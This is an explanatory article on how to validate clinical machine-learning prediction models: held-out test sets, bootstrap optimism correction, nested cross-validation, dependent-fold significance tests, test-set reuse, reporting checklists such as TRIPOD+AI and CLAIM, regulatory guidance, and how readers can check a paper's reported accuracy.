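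To test this, researchers could vary the experiment by drawing some samples of 100 at random from a large collection and others from a single scanner and a narrow age range. They would then train and test within each sample and report every result. If the uniform samples scored higher on average, uniformity would be part of the explanation. In a partial check in the preprint, the mix of scanners in the training sample explained only 0.79% of the variance in accuracy. But the test set always contained a mixture of people, so the check did not show whether uniform test patients are easier to classify.

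Retesting the models from small studies on closely similar patients would also help explain their higher reported accuracy. Accuracy should fall if optimism or a lucky test set raised the original score, but not if uniform patients did. The cardiovascular models that Venema and colleagues rated at high risk of bias lost accuracy on closely similar patients, but that comparison did not look at small studies separately.

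Separating optimism from selective publication requires a different comparison. If optimism caused the link between study size and accuracy, the link should be weaker among studies with a clean test, but not among studies that journals agreed to publish before the results were known. If selective publication caused it, the link should be weaker only among the studies accepted in advance.

Current reviews can rarely make such comparisons. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* found higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms in studies with at most 1,000 participants. However, accuracy also differed between studies from Asia and those from elsewhere, and region and sample size may be confounded. *The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a review of brain-scan models for depression, also found that accuracy varied with sample size.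 Its funnel-plot test did not detect publication bias, but the p-value of 0.07 is too close to the usual thresholds to rule it out.

Accuracy does not always fall as sample size grows. *The Machine Learning Models in Major Cardiovascular Adverse Events Prediction* found no effect of sample size, but it covered only ten studies and could easily have missed one. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), which compares models across many clinical tasks, found no simple relation between sample size and accuracy. One heart-surgery model in that comparison had an AUC of 0.83 with 227,087 patients, while several small studies reported much higher values. Those higher values could reflect easier tasks, richer data or optimistic validation.

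## Is a single held-out test set the best remedy?

A held-out test set removes systematic optimism, but if the set is small, its score can be far too high or too low by chance. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a study with few patients should have one. Many machine-learning researchers want part of the data set aside until the model is finished. Steyerberg, Harrell, Collins and other medical statisticians prefer to build the model using every patient's data and use resampling to estimate its optimism.

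### The case for locking data away

A test set protects against choices that nobody recorded. Suppose the hospital team tries 50 algorithms, drops a few proteins after looking at a chart, and forgets much of what it did. If none of this involved the test patients, the finished model is independent of them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the model's score on those patients is then a valid estimate of its accuracy, with a valid confidence interval.

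Resampling can correct only for steps that a program repeats on each resample. If a researcher adds a protein because it looked promising in a plot, the program can't repeat that choice, even across 500 resamples, so the optimism it caused stays in the result.

A split also needs only one round of training, which matters when a large neural network takes days to train. Collins and colleagues generally oppose splitting but accept that it may be necessary for such models, or when data-sharing rules keep two databases apart, and they want both parts to be very large. In *Split-Sample Model Validation*, Harrell (2017) sees an advantage in a split only when another researcher holds the test data, as the organisers of the 2018 depression competition did.

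### What a split costs in a small study

If the hospital team puts 30% of its 200 patients in the test set, the set will have 12 diseased and 48 healthy patients. A common approximation for the standard error of an AUC of A, measured on n₁ diseased and n₂ healthy patients, is

√{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁ × n₂)}.

For an AUC of 0.80, this gives 0.081. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.64 to 0.96, so the model could be barely useful or nearly perfect. A larger test set narrows the interval but leaves fewer diseased patients to learn from:

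| Share of patients in test set | Diseased and healthy test patients | Diseased patients left for training | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 and 32 | 32 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 30% | 12 and 48 | 28 | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| 50% | 20 and 80 | 20 | 0.68 to 0.92 |

Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research* (2018), criticises a leukaemia study that tested its model on ten patients. Three of them relapsed, and the model separated these three perfectly from the other seven. Steyerberg simulated 100,000 tests of this size for models whose true AUC was known, then did the same for larger test sets. The table shows the range that contained 95% of the measured AUCs:

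| Test patients | True AUC 0.7 | True AUC 0.8 | True AUC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with the outcome, 7 without | 0.29 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 1.00 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 100 with, 233 without | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| 500 with, 1,167 without | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

In the smallest test, a model with a true AUC of 0.7 had a 6% chance of a perfect score and a 15% chance of scoring worse than guessing. Steyerberg recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. To get 100 diseased patients into a 30% test set, the hospital team would need nearly 1,700 patients in all.

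Splitting the data can also weaken the model. Collins and colleagues drew samples of various sizes from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted a logistic regression for death within 28 days, with four real predictors and ten noise variables. A sample of 200 has about 31 deaths, and a 70/30 split leaves about 21 of those deaths to fit 14 coefficients and 9 to test the model. In small samples, the test AUC varied widely and was usually well below 0.815, the AUC of a model fitted to the whole trial. Bootstrap estimates from samples of the same size came closest to 0.815.

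This comparison somewhat favours the bootstrap, because a model fitted to 200 patients with ten noise predictors would rarely reach 0.815 on new patients. An estimate near 0.815 may therefore still be too high for that model. The low test scores are partly correct, because the models were worse.

Harrell considers splitting unstable below about 20,000 patients, because a second random split would often produce a different model and score. A team with a disappointing result may try another split, and Harrell notes that some fail to mention that the reported test was their third attempt. Harrell also objects that if a team later recombines the data to train a better model, that model is untested. But cross-validation has the same limitation, because the team trains its final model on all the patients and has none left to test it on. In both cases, the score comes from models trained on fewer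 patients and is usually slightly too low for the final model.

In *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, 84 of the 233 models with internal validation relied on a random split, which the reviewers considered inadequate. Their criticism is reasonable because a single split gives an imprecise score, but that score is not inflated on average if the team makes the split once and uses it once. Scores become inflated when teams split the data again or publish only the lucky results.

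Splitting the data can make a model look less accurate than it would be if trained on all of it. *Prediction error estimation* (Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer, 2005) found that simple splits gave seriously biased error rates in small studies that chose features from thousands of candidates, while ten-fold cross-validation was among the least biased methods. This is probably because a model trained on only part of a small sample makes more mistakes than one trained on nearly all of it.

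### Bootstrap optimism correction

The bootstrap treats the study's own patients as if they were the whole population. It draws new samples from them, builds a model on each, and measures how far the model's score falls when it moves from its own sample to the full group. That fall is an estimate of how far the real model's score will fall on new patients. For the hospital team, the steps are:

1. Build the model on all 200 patients and measure its AUC on the same patients. Suppose this apparent AUC is 0.85.
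2. Draw 200 patients at random from the 200, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Build a new model on this resample, repeating every step of development, including feature selection and tuning.
4. Measure the new model's AUC on its own resample and on the original 200 patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500. Suppose the AUCs average 0.87 on the resamples and 0.80 on the original patients.
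6. Take the difference, 0.87 − 0.80 = 0.07, as the optimism, and subtract it from the apparent AUC. The corrected AUC is 0.85 − 0.07 = 0.78.

The team reports 0.78 for the model from step 1 and discards the 500 others.

Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, give an example in which the correction changes the conclusion. They predicted death in 2,188 heart attack patients using logistic regression. The apparent AUC was 0.832 with 17 predictors and 0.819 with eight. After correction, the AUCs were 0.811 and 0.810, so nearly all of the apparent gain from the nine extra predictors was optimism.

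In simulations by Iba and colleagues, this correction and the .632 and .632+ versions of the bootstrap all worked well with at least ten events per variable. In smaller samples, all three were biased, and not always in the same direction. Smith and colleagues compared methods on small sets of screening and birth records. The bootstrap and repeated cross-validation gave unbiased estimates, while single splits and unrepeated cross-validation were biased, less accurate or both.

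The bootstrap fails if the team leaves part of the modelling out of step 3. In the earlier example of 500 useless proteins, the ten that looked best in all 200 patients gave an AUC of about 0.85. If every new model starts from those ten, it will score about 0.85 on both its resample and the original patients. The estimated optimism will be close to zero, so the correction leaves the useless model's AUC at about 0.85. In the psychiatry review, only 9 of 38 bootstrapped models were free of this fault.

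The bootstrap can overestimate the accuracy of very flexible models even if the team repeats every step. Suppose the diagnoses are coin tosses and a nearest-neighbour model copies the diagnosis of the most similar training patient. The model is right for 100% of the patients it was trained on, whether those are the original patients or a resample. When trained on a resample and tested on the original patients, it is right for the 63% who were in the resample and for half of the other 37%, or about 82% altogether. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 percentage points and the corrected accuracy is 82%, although the model is right for only 50% of new patients.

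Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, found a similar failure in real data. They trained random forests to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, using 9.6 million visits, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide. They then tested the forests on 3.8 million later visits:

| Method | AUC estimated during development | AUC on later visits |
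|---|---|---|
| Train on half the patients, test on the other half | 0.846 | 0.814 |
| Train on everyone, cross-validate | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Train on everyone, bootstrap correction | 0.878 | 0.811 |

Changes in patients and care over the years may explain part of each fall, but they cannot explain why the bootstrap estimate was 0.046 higher than the cross-validation estimate for the same model and data. The cross-validation estimate was the best of 12 combinations of settings, but with so many visits, picking the best should have inflated it only slightly.

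These results also complicate the argument against splitting. Collins and colleagues write that in very large data sets, apparent performance should be a good approximation of true performance. Here the apparent AUC must have been even higher than 0.878, despite the millions of visits. Training on half the patients did not make the forest worse, though the confidence interval from the test half was 36% wider than the cross-validation interval.

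### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation never scores a model on a patient who helped to train or tune it, so it can cope with flexible models. It runs one cross-validation inside another. The inner loop makes the choices, and the outer loop measures how well the resulting models work. Varma and Simon used it to remove nearly all the bias from tuning. The hospital team would proceed as follows:

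1. **Outer loop.** Divide the 200 patients into five folds of 40 and set one fold aside.
2. **Inner loop.** Divide the other 160 patients into four folds of 40. For each depth (2, 5 and 10), train a tree on three of these folds, picking its ten proteins from those 120 patients alone, and score it on the fourth. Rotate through the four folds and keep the depth with the best average.
3. **Back in the outer loop.** Pick ten proteins afresh from the 160 patients, train a tree of the chosen depth on them, and score it on the 40 patients set aside in step 1.
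4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for the other four outer folds, and report the average of the five scores from step 3.
5. To get the final model, apply the inner loop's procedure to all 200 patients and train one tree with the depth it selects.

Each of the five outer folds requires 12 trees to choose the depth and one more to test the choice, so the estimate takes 65 trees. The inner loop may choose a depth of 5 in four folds and 2 in the other. The estimate is still valid, but the disagreement shows that the team's data do not clearly favour one depth.

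Only the outer scores are fair estimates. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a simulation study from chemistry, found no selection bias in the outer loop's errors but called the inner loop's errors "untrustworthy". The outer scores come from trees trained on 160 patients, so they will usually be slightly too low for the final tree, which is trained on 200.

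The result also depends on how the patients are divided into folds. The team can reduce this dependence by repeating the procedure with new folds and averaging the results. Harrell estimates that ten-fold cross-validation needs about 100 repeats to be as good as the bootstrap. Repeating the team's procedure 100 times would mean fitting 6,500 decision trees, which is easy, but fitting that many large neural networks would be impractical.

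*Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* found that nested cross-validation does not remove the bias that arises when a laboratory handles the two groups' samples differently.

### Confidence intervals from cross-validation

Cross-validation tests the model on all 40 diseased patients instead of 12. If these patients counted as a separate test set, the interval around an AUC of 0.80 would narrow from 0.64–0.96 to about 0.71–0.89. But the folds are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three-quarters of their patients, and each patient is used for testing in one round and for training in the other four.

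*Cross-validation* (2021) shows that the usual intervals don't account for this and are too narrow. In difficult cases they miss the true error two to three times as often as they should, so a 95% interval could be wrong 10% to 15% of the time. The paper proposes a wider interval, which it also calls nested cross-validation, but uses it to measure uncertainty, not to tune a model. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) confirmed that this interval contains the true error more often than the usual one does, but in small samples its width varied and it tended to be wider than necessary.

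### Comparing two models fold by fold

Dependence between folds does more damage when a study compares models. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026), reviewed papers from journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of 1,875 studies that compared models, 1,008 did not clearly report any statistical test or confidence interval. Another 210 ran a statistical test on results from the folds and described it clearly enough to judge. In 204 of these (97%), the test assumed that the folds were independent.

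A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a study has J differences in score between two models, one for each test fold. Each difference has variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

(s²/J) × [1 + (J − 1)r],

but a standard paired t-test estimates it, on average, as (s²/J) × (1 − r). With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times the estimate. Two equally good models will then appear significantly different about 15% of the time instead of 5%. If the study repeats the ten folds 30 times and treats the results as 300 independent differences, the true variance is 34 times the estimate and the false positive rate is about 74%.

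Zeng and colleagues found similar rates in simulations covering 420 scenarios, with an average false positive rate of about 19% for a single run of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% for 30 repeats. They stress that this does not make 97% of the findings false. A large difference between models may remain significant under a valid test, and dependence between folds does not inflate the accuracy figures.

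Valid tests exist, but they have drawbacks. The corrected resampled t-test assumes that the correlation equals the share of patients in each test fold, and it still gave somewhat too many false positives in one set of simulations. Zeng and colleagues propose SHARP, a test that repeatedly splits the patients into two halves and cross-validates within each. Because the halves share no patients, the test can estimate the correlation from the data, but each model has less than half the patients to train on. A single held-out test set avoids the problem, since its patients are independent and an ordinary paired test is valid. But Zeng and colleagues advise against it for small samples because the answer can depend heavily on the split.

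Researchers can also search for a significant result by varying the number of folds and repeats. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* (2025), Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues made two equally good versions of a brain-scan classifier by adding a random change to one copy and subtracting it from the other. In one data set, running cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of comparisons with a "significant" difference by an average of 49 percentage points. With the corrected test, the result still depended on the number of folds and repeats.

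### Repeated use of one test set

A held-out test set loses its advantage if a team keeps reusing it. If the team lists its models in advance and tests them all, it can correct for the number of tests. Dwork and colleagues studied the harder case in which each result influences what the team tries next.

Suppose a team has 101 models that guess at random, and checks only whether each one is right for more than half of 60 test patients. It reverses the predictions of any model that falls below half, then takes the majority vote of all 101 for each patient. After the reversals, each model is right for about 55% of the test patients. Combining these small advantages makes the majority vote right for about 85% of them, but it is right for only 50% of new patients. Reporting the best of the 101 models would have given about 66%, so combining the models inflates the score much more than selecting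 the best one.

Dwork and colleagues' solution, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the team and the test data. The program compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, it reports only that. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added. The 101 guessing models would have training scores of around 50%, and the program would nearly always report that their test scores were close to this, provided its threshold allows for chance differences. The team would then not learn which models had been lucky on the test patients.

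The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, but only if the number of times the team overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this condition as a limit of the method and proposes using a test set to confirm hypotheses before publication instead.

Methods that add noise to test results are probably of little use for small clinical studies. In a test set of 60 patients, each patient accounts for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, and noise large enough to hide individual patients' results would also hide most real differences between models.

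### Differences too small for the test set

A clean test set can also be too small for the claim a paper makes. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. The papers covered image classification (126) and outlining organs or tumours (the rest). More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers supported the claim with a significance test.

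About 65% of the classification papers had a test set, with a median of 500 images. The median gain in accuracy over the next-best method was one percentage point, which on 500 images is a net gain of five correct classifications. Suppose the two models differ on 51 images, with the new one right on 28 and the old one on 23. If the models were equally good, the net gain would typically vary by about √51, or seven images, from one test set to another, so a gain of five could easily be due to chance.

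Christodoulou and colleagues estimated, for each paper, the probability that the winning method was not actually better. It exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and exceeded 30% in 58%. The estimates depend on how often two models are right about the same images, which papers rarely report, so the researchers used typical values from other data. Their conclusion held when they varied those values.

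They calculated that a test set needs at least 4,000 images, eight times the median, to show a gain of one percentage point. In the example above, eight times as many images would give a net gain of 40 with a chance variation of about 20, which is just enough to be significant.

### Which method suits which study?

The two sides disagree largely because they have different kinds of study in mind. The statisticians' advice fits a regression with a few predictors, where a program can easily repeat every step. The case for a locked test set is stronger when models are flexible, training is slow and people make many choices by hand.

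| Study | Suitable method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Few patients, regression with a handful of predictors | Bootstrap correction with at least 500 resamples | Bias with fewer than about ten events per variable |
| Few patients, with many candidate features or a flexible model | Repeated nested cross-validation | Choices made outside the loops, and intervals that are too narrow |
| Large data set, model too slow to refit | One held-out test set with at least 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients | Repeated use of the test set |
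| Choices made by hand, such as the wording of prompts | One held-out test set, preferably kept by someone else | Too few patients for a precise score |
| Comparison of two similar models | One large test set, or cross-validation with a test that allows for dependent folds | Differences smaller than the test can detect |
| Patients from several hospitals or regions | Cross-validation that leaves out one hospital or region at a time | Small hospitals, whose individual scores are imprecise |

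Collins and colleagues illustrate the last method with a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. Its developers built the model using all their data, which covered 74,944 people in nine regions of the United Kingdom. They then left out each region in turn, rebuilt the model on the other eight, and tested it on the region left out. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 every time. A single random split would have given an average score without showing whether the model worked equally well in every region.

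With 200 patients and 500 proteins, the hospital team would do best to use repeated nested cross-validation, report a wide interval and describe the model as exploratory. If the team has already made choices by hand using all 200 patients, neither resampling nor a late split can undo their effect. It would then have to freeze the model and test it on patients recruited afterwards, which also keeps all 200 patients available for training.

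## What do standards and regulators require, and how can a reader check a paper?

Readers can judge a test only from what its authors write about it. Several standards now apply, and they mix rules for reporting (what authors should disclose) with rules for conduct (how they should run the study). A paper can follow every reporting rule and still describe a bad test.

### Rules about reporting

TRIPOD+AI has a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model. Under item 12a, authors describe how they used their data, including whether they split them. Item 12c covers every step of building the model, including tuning, and item 9a covers any selection of predictors beforehand. If the hospital team had picked its ten proteins using all 200 patients, it would have to disclose this under item 9a. Authors also report how they set any cut-off (item 15) and the number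 of patients, and of patients with the outcome, in each analysis (item 21).

All of these requirements concern disclosure. Collins and colleagues write that the guideline "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model". Their glossary recommends separate evaluation data, but no checklist item requires it. A team that trained and tested its decision tree on the same 200 patients could therefore comply by plainly reporting that it did so.

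The main checklist for medical imaging is CLAIM, which Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues updated to 44 items in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2024). Under item 19, authors report how they assigned cases to training, tuning and testing, and in what proportions. Under item 26, they describe how they chose the final model from all those they trained, and justify choosing more than one to run on the test set if they did so. If a team scored three models on its test patients and reported the best, an honest answer to item 26 would reveal this.

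CLAIM also has rules about how to conduct a study. Authors should state whether they split the data by patient or by image (item 20), and the guidance adds that images should generally be separate "at the patient level or higher". Authors who did no external testing have to justify its absence (item 33). Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" and recommend "tuning", "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.

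Item 19 of CLAIM encourages teams with public data to use the established split, so that their results are comparable with earlier ones. But an established split can contain duplicates, as one for eye scans did, and a team that used it without checking would have the same leak between training and test data.

STARD-AI, published in September 2025, covers studies that measure the accuracy of an AI diagnostic test (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, its AI-specific topics include the origin of the data, pre-processing, algorithm development and external evaluation. The 2021 STARD-AI protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, suggested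 using TRIPOD instead when a study mainly develops or validates a model that estimates each patient's probability of disease. Many diagnostic papers build a model and also measure its accuracy, so both guidelines can be relevant.

*REFORMS* (2023) is a checklist for machine-learning research in any science. It requires researchers to describe their data split or cross-validation folds, explain how they handled duplicates or related cases in the training and test data, and justify each feature as legitimate for the task. Kapoor and Narayanan's "model info sheets" cover leakage in more detail, with 21 questions based on their eight types of leakage. Researchers must argue that their model is free of each type, so a team that selected features before splitting the data may notice the mistake while writing the argument.

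### Rules about conduct

Moons and colleagues wrote PROBAST+AI for people who judge studies, such as reviewers and journal editors. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Four of the evaluation questions are especially relevant here:

- Did the researchers avoid relying on apparent performance alone (4.1)?
- If they corrected for a rare outcome, did they evaluate the model on data without that correction (4.4)?
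- If they split the data, is there evidence that they avoided leakage (4.5)?
- If they used resampling, did they repeat every development step inside it (4.6)?

A "no" counts against the study but doesn't necessarily mean a high risk of bias. An assessor may still rate the overall risk of bias as low for a model without external validation if the researchers developed it on a large data set and validated it internally. Moons and colleagues also distinguish the quality of a model from the credibility of its score. A badly built model can have a trustworthy score, though that score will probably be low.

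The table matches a reader's questions with the most relevant items. A dash means that no item deals specifically with the question.

| What the reader wants to know | TRIPOD+AI | CLAIM | PROBAST+AI (evaluation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many patients, and how many with the disease, are in each group? | 21 | 36 | 4.2 |
| How did the team split the data? | 12a | 19 | 4.5 |
| Did it split by patient or by image? | – | 20 | 4.5 |
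| Which data chose the features? | 9a, 12c | – | 4.5, 4.6 |
| Which data chose the settings and the final model? | 12c | 25, 26 | 4.5, 4.6 |
| How did the team choose the cut-off? | 15 | – | – |
| Which data produced the reported scores? | 12a, 23a | 37 | 4.1 |
| Is the code available? | 18f | 43 | – |

### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its draft guidance on developing AI-enabled medical devices and applying to market them. The final version was probably still pending in late 2026. Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, told a conference that the centre planned to issue it, MedTech Dive reported. An FDA agenda puts it on the "B-list" of documents that the agency will publish if resources permit. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical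 robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Even final FDA guidance is not law. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's standard statement that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". In 2021, the FDA drew up a list of good machine-learning practices with the Canadian and British regulators. One of its principles is that developers should keep training and test sets independent, taking into account shared patients, sites and ways of acquiring the data. The principle does not specify a method or sample size.

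In August 2025, the FDA issued guidance on plans for changing a device after approval, in which a company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. These plans make reuse of test data a practical concern. If a company tests every update on the same patients and keeps the versions that score best, their data gradually becomes tuning data. The agency was still asking for views on devices based on generative AI in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper on topics including evaluation before marketing (FDA, 2026).

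Outsiders can rarely check the evidence behind an approved device. Lunde (2026) searched for studies of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. The other devices may well have had a proper held-out test, because a company can submit its results to the FDA without publishing them.

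The European Union's AI Act defines "validation data" as data for evaluating and tuning a trained system, and "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. It therefore uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense, unlike PROBAST+AI. Its rules for high-risk systems require relevant and sufficiently representative data sets, but do not specify how to split them or require that each patient's data stay in only one set.

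### Do checklists change practice?

McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022) write in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* that reporting guidelines can make research reports more complete, especially when researchers know the guidelines well. However, more complete reports do not necessarily describe better tests.

Authors' claims to have followed a checklist are not very reliable. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review by Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli of papers that cited the CLAIM checklist. In 70 papers (59%), the authors mentioned some kind of adherence but gave no proof. When the reviewers checked claims item by item, an average of 81% were valid.

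A paper's claim to have followed a reporting guideline can mean little. *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma, Brain Metastasis* states that the researchers selected and followed the STARD-AI guidelines after searching a registry of guidelines, which they last accessed in January 2022. The final STARD-AI checklist came out more than three years later, so they could not have followed it, though they may have worked from the 2021 protocol.

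There is little sign so far that study conduct has improved. Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues appraised 80 studies of models for drug-resistant infections and found no clear rise in external validation over time. Only 16% of the studies justified their sample size, as TRIPOD+AI recommends, and 24% released a model that a reader could apply. Many of the studies came out before TRIPOD+AI, so these figures are better evidence of practice before the guideline than of its effect.

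A fair test of a checklist would compare similar papers with and without a requirement to use it, since authors who volunteer to use one may be more careful anyway. Researchers also need a consistent way to score compliance. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system, which should make it easier to compare fields. In AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the developers of REFORMS call a checklist "far from enough" to fix the problems of machine-learning research.

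### Reading one paper in order

Saeheaw's 2026 study of a gene panel for pancreatic tumours is a useful example because it contains two scores for the same method, one much more trustworthy than the other.

**How many patients are there, and how many have the disease?** The study has 130 tissue samples, 69 of them from tumours, and 15,960 candidate genes. The smaller group has about 0.004 samples per gene, so any score that does not account for the gene selection is likely to be far too high. A reader should also look for the number of patients, because in cancer research the comparison tissue often comes from the same patients as the tumours. If one of a patient's two samples were used for training and the other for testing, the score could even be too low, because a model that matched the two samples would tend to give the wrong diagnosis.

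**When were the data split, and which samples were used to make choices?** The AUC of 0.886 from nested cross-validation is a test result, but the final panel's AUC of 0.942 is not, because it was measured on the same 130 samples that were used to choose the panel's 20 genes. Sensitivity, unlike AUC, depends on a cut-off, so a reader interested in it would also have to find out which samples were used to set the cut-off.

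**How many models did the team try?** Saeheaw compared 15 methods, whose nested AUCs ranged from 0.877 to 0.900. By the formula used earlier for test sets, an AUC of 0.886 has a standard error of about 0.03 with this many samples. All the methods were scored on the same samples, so their errors partly cancel in a comparison, but a range of 0.023 is still weak evidence that any one method is best. The genetic algorithm also tried many panels within each run, but the nested procedure accounts for that search.

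The better forecast is 0.886, with a rough 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.94. It applies to the procedure for selecting genes, not to the published list of 20 genes, which would have to be tested on new patients. "Validation" here means cross-validation within one data set. The second public data set could not serve as external validation because it contained only duplicates of samples from the first.

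### When the paper does not answer

When a paper omits details needed to check its accuracy, the reader should treat that accuracy as unverified rather than wrong. Moons and colleagues provide the answer "no information" and the rating "unclear" for such cases. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a systematic review, used the original PROBAST rather than PROBAST+AI, partly because many of its studies lacked AI-specific details, such as how they had prevented leakage. The reviewers expected PROBAST+AI ratings to reflect poor reporting more than "demonstrated bias".

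How much this omission matters depends on the study. Suppose a paper reports an AUC of 0.85 from 200 patients and 500 candidate proteins, but not whether the team picked its ten proteins before or after splitting the data. By the earlier calculation, a useless model would average 0.85 if the team picked the proteins before the split, so the result is no evidence that the model works. If doctors had named the ten proteins in advance, this fault could not have occurred.

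When a paper doesn't say which patients the model was scored on, a reader can sometimes infer it with arithmetic. If a study has 40 diseased patients and eight of them are in the test set, sensitivity on the test set can only be a multiple of 12.5%. A reported sensitivity of 90% can't come from those eight patients, but it is exactly 36 out of 40, which suggests that the authors scored the model on everyone in the study. This check doesn't work if the authors averaged over several splits or counted images instead of patients.

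Supplementary files and study protocols may contain the missing details, and a reader can also ask the authors. The most useful question is usually what they did with the test patients' diagnoses before the final test.

### What only the code can show

Some faults can't be detected from the text of a paper, even a carefully written one. The sentence "We selected ten proteins and held out 20% of patients" is true whether the team selected the proteins before or after setting those patients aside. A reader with the code can find the line that splits the data and check whether any earlier line uses the diagnoses. The reader can also check whether the team filled in missing values, balanced the groups or made altered copies of images before the split.

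The reader can then look for every later use of the test data. For example, a paper may mention only "early stopping", while its code uses the test score to choose when to stop training. A loop over random seeds that saves the highest test score is another warning sign. The reader usually needs the data as well to find duplicates or several images from one patient.

Under TRIPOD+AI, authors need only report whether their code is available, so a paper can comply by stating that it is not. Published code may be a tidied final version that omits models the team tried and dropped. A dated protocol makes such omissions easier to spot, and test data held by an outside party limit the harm they can cause.

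Peer review and heavy citation are poor substitutes for these checks. In 2023, AI Snake Oil described a cancer study, published in *Nature* in 2020, that had collected more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.
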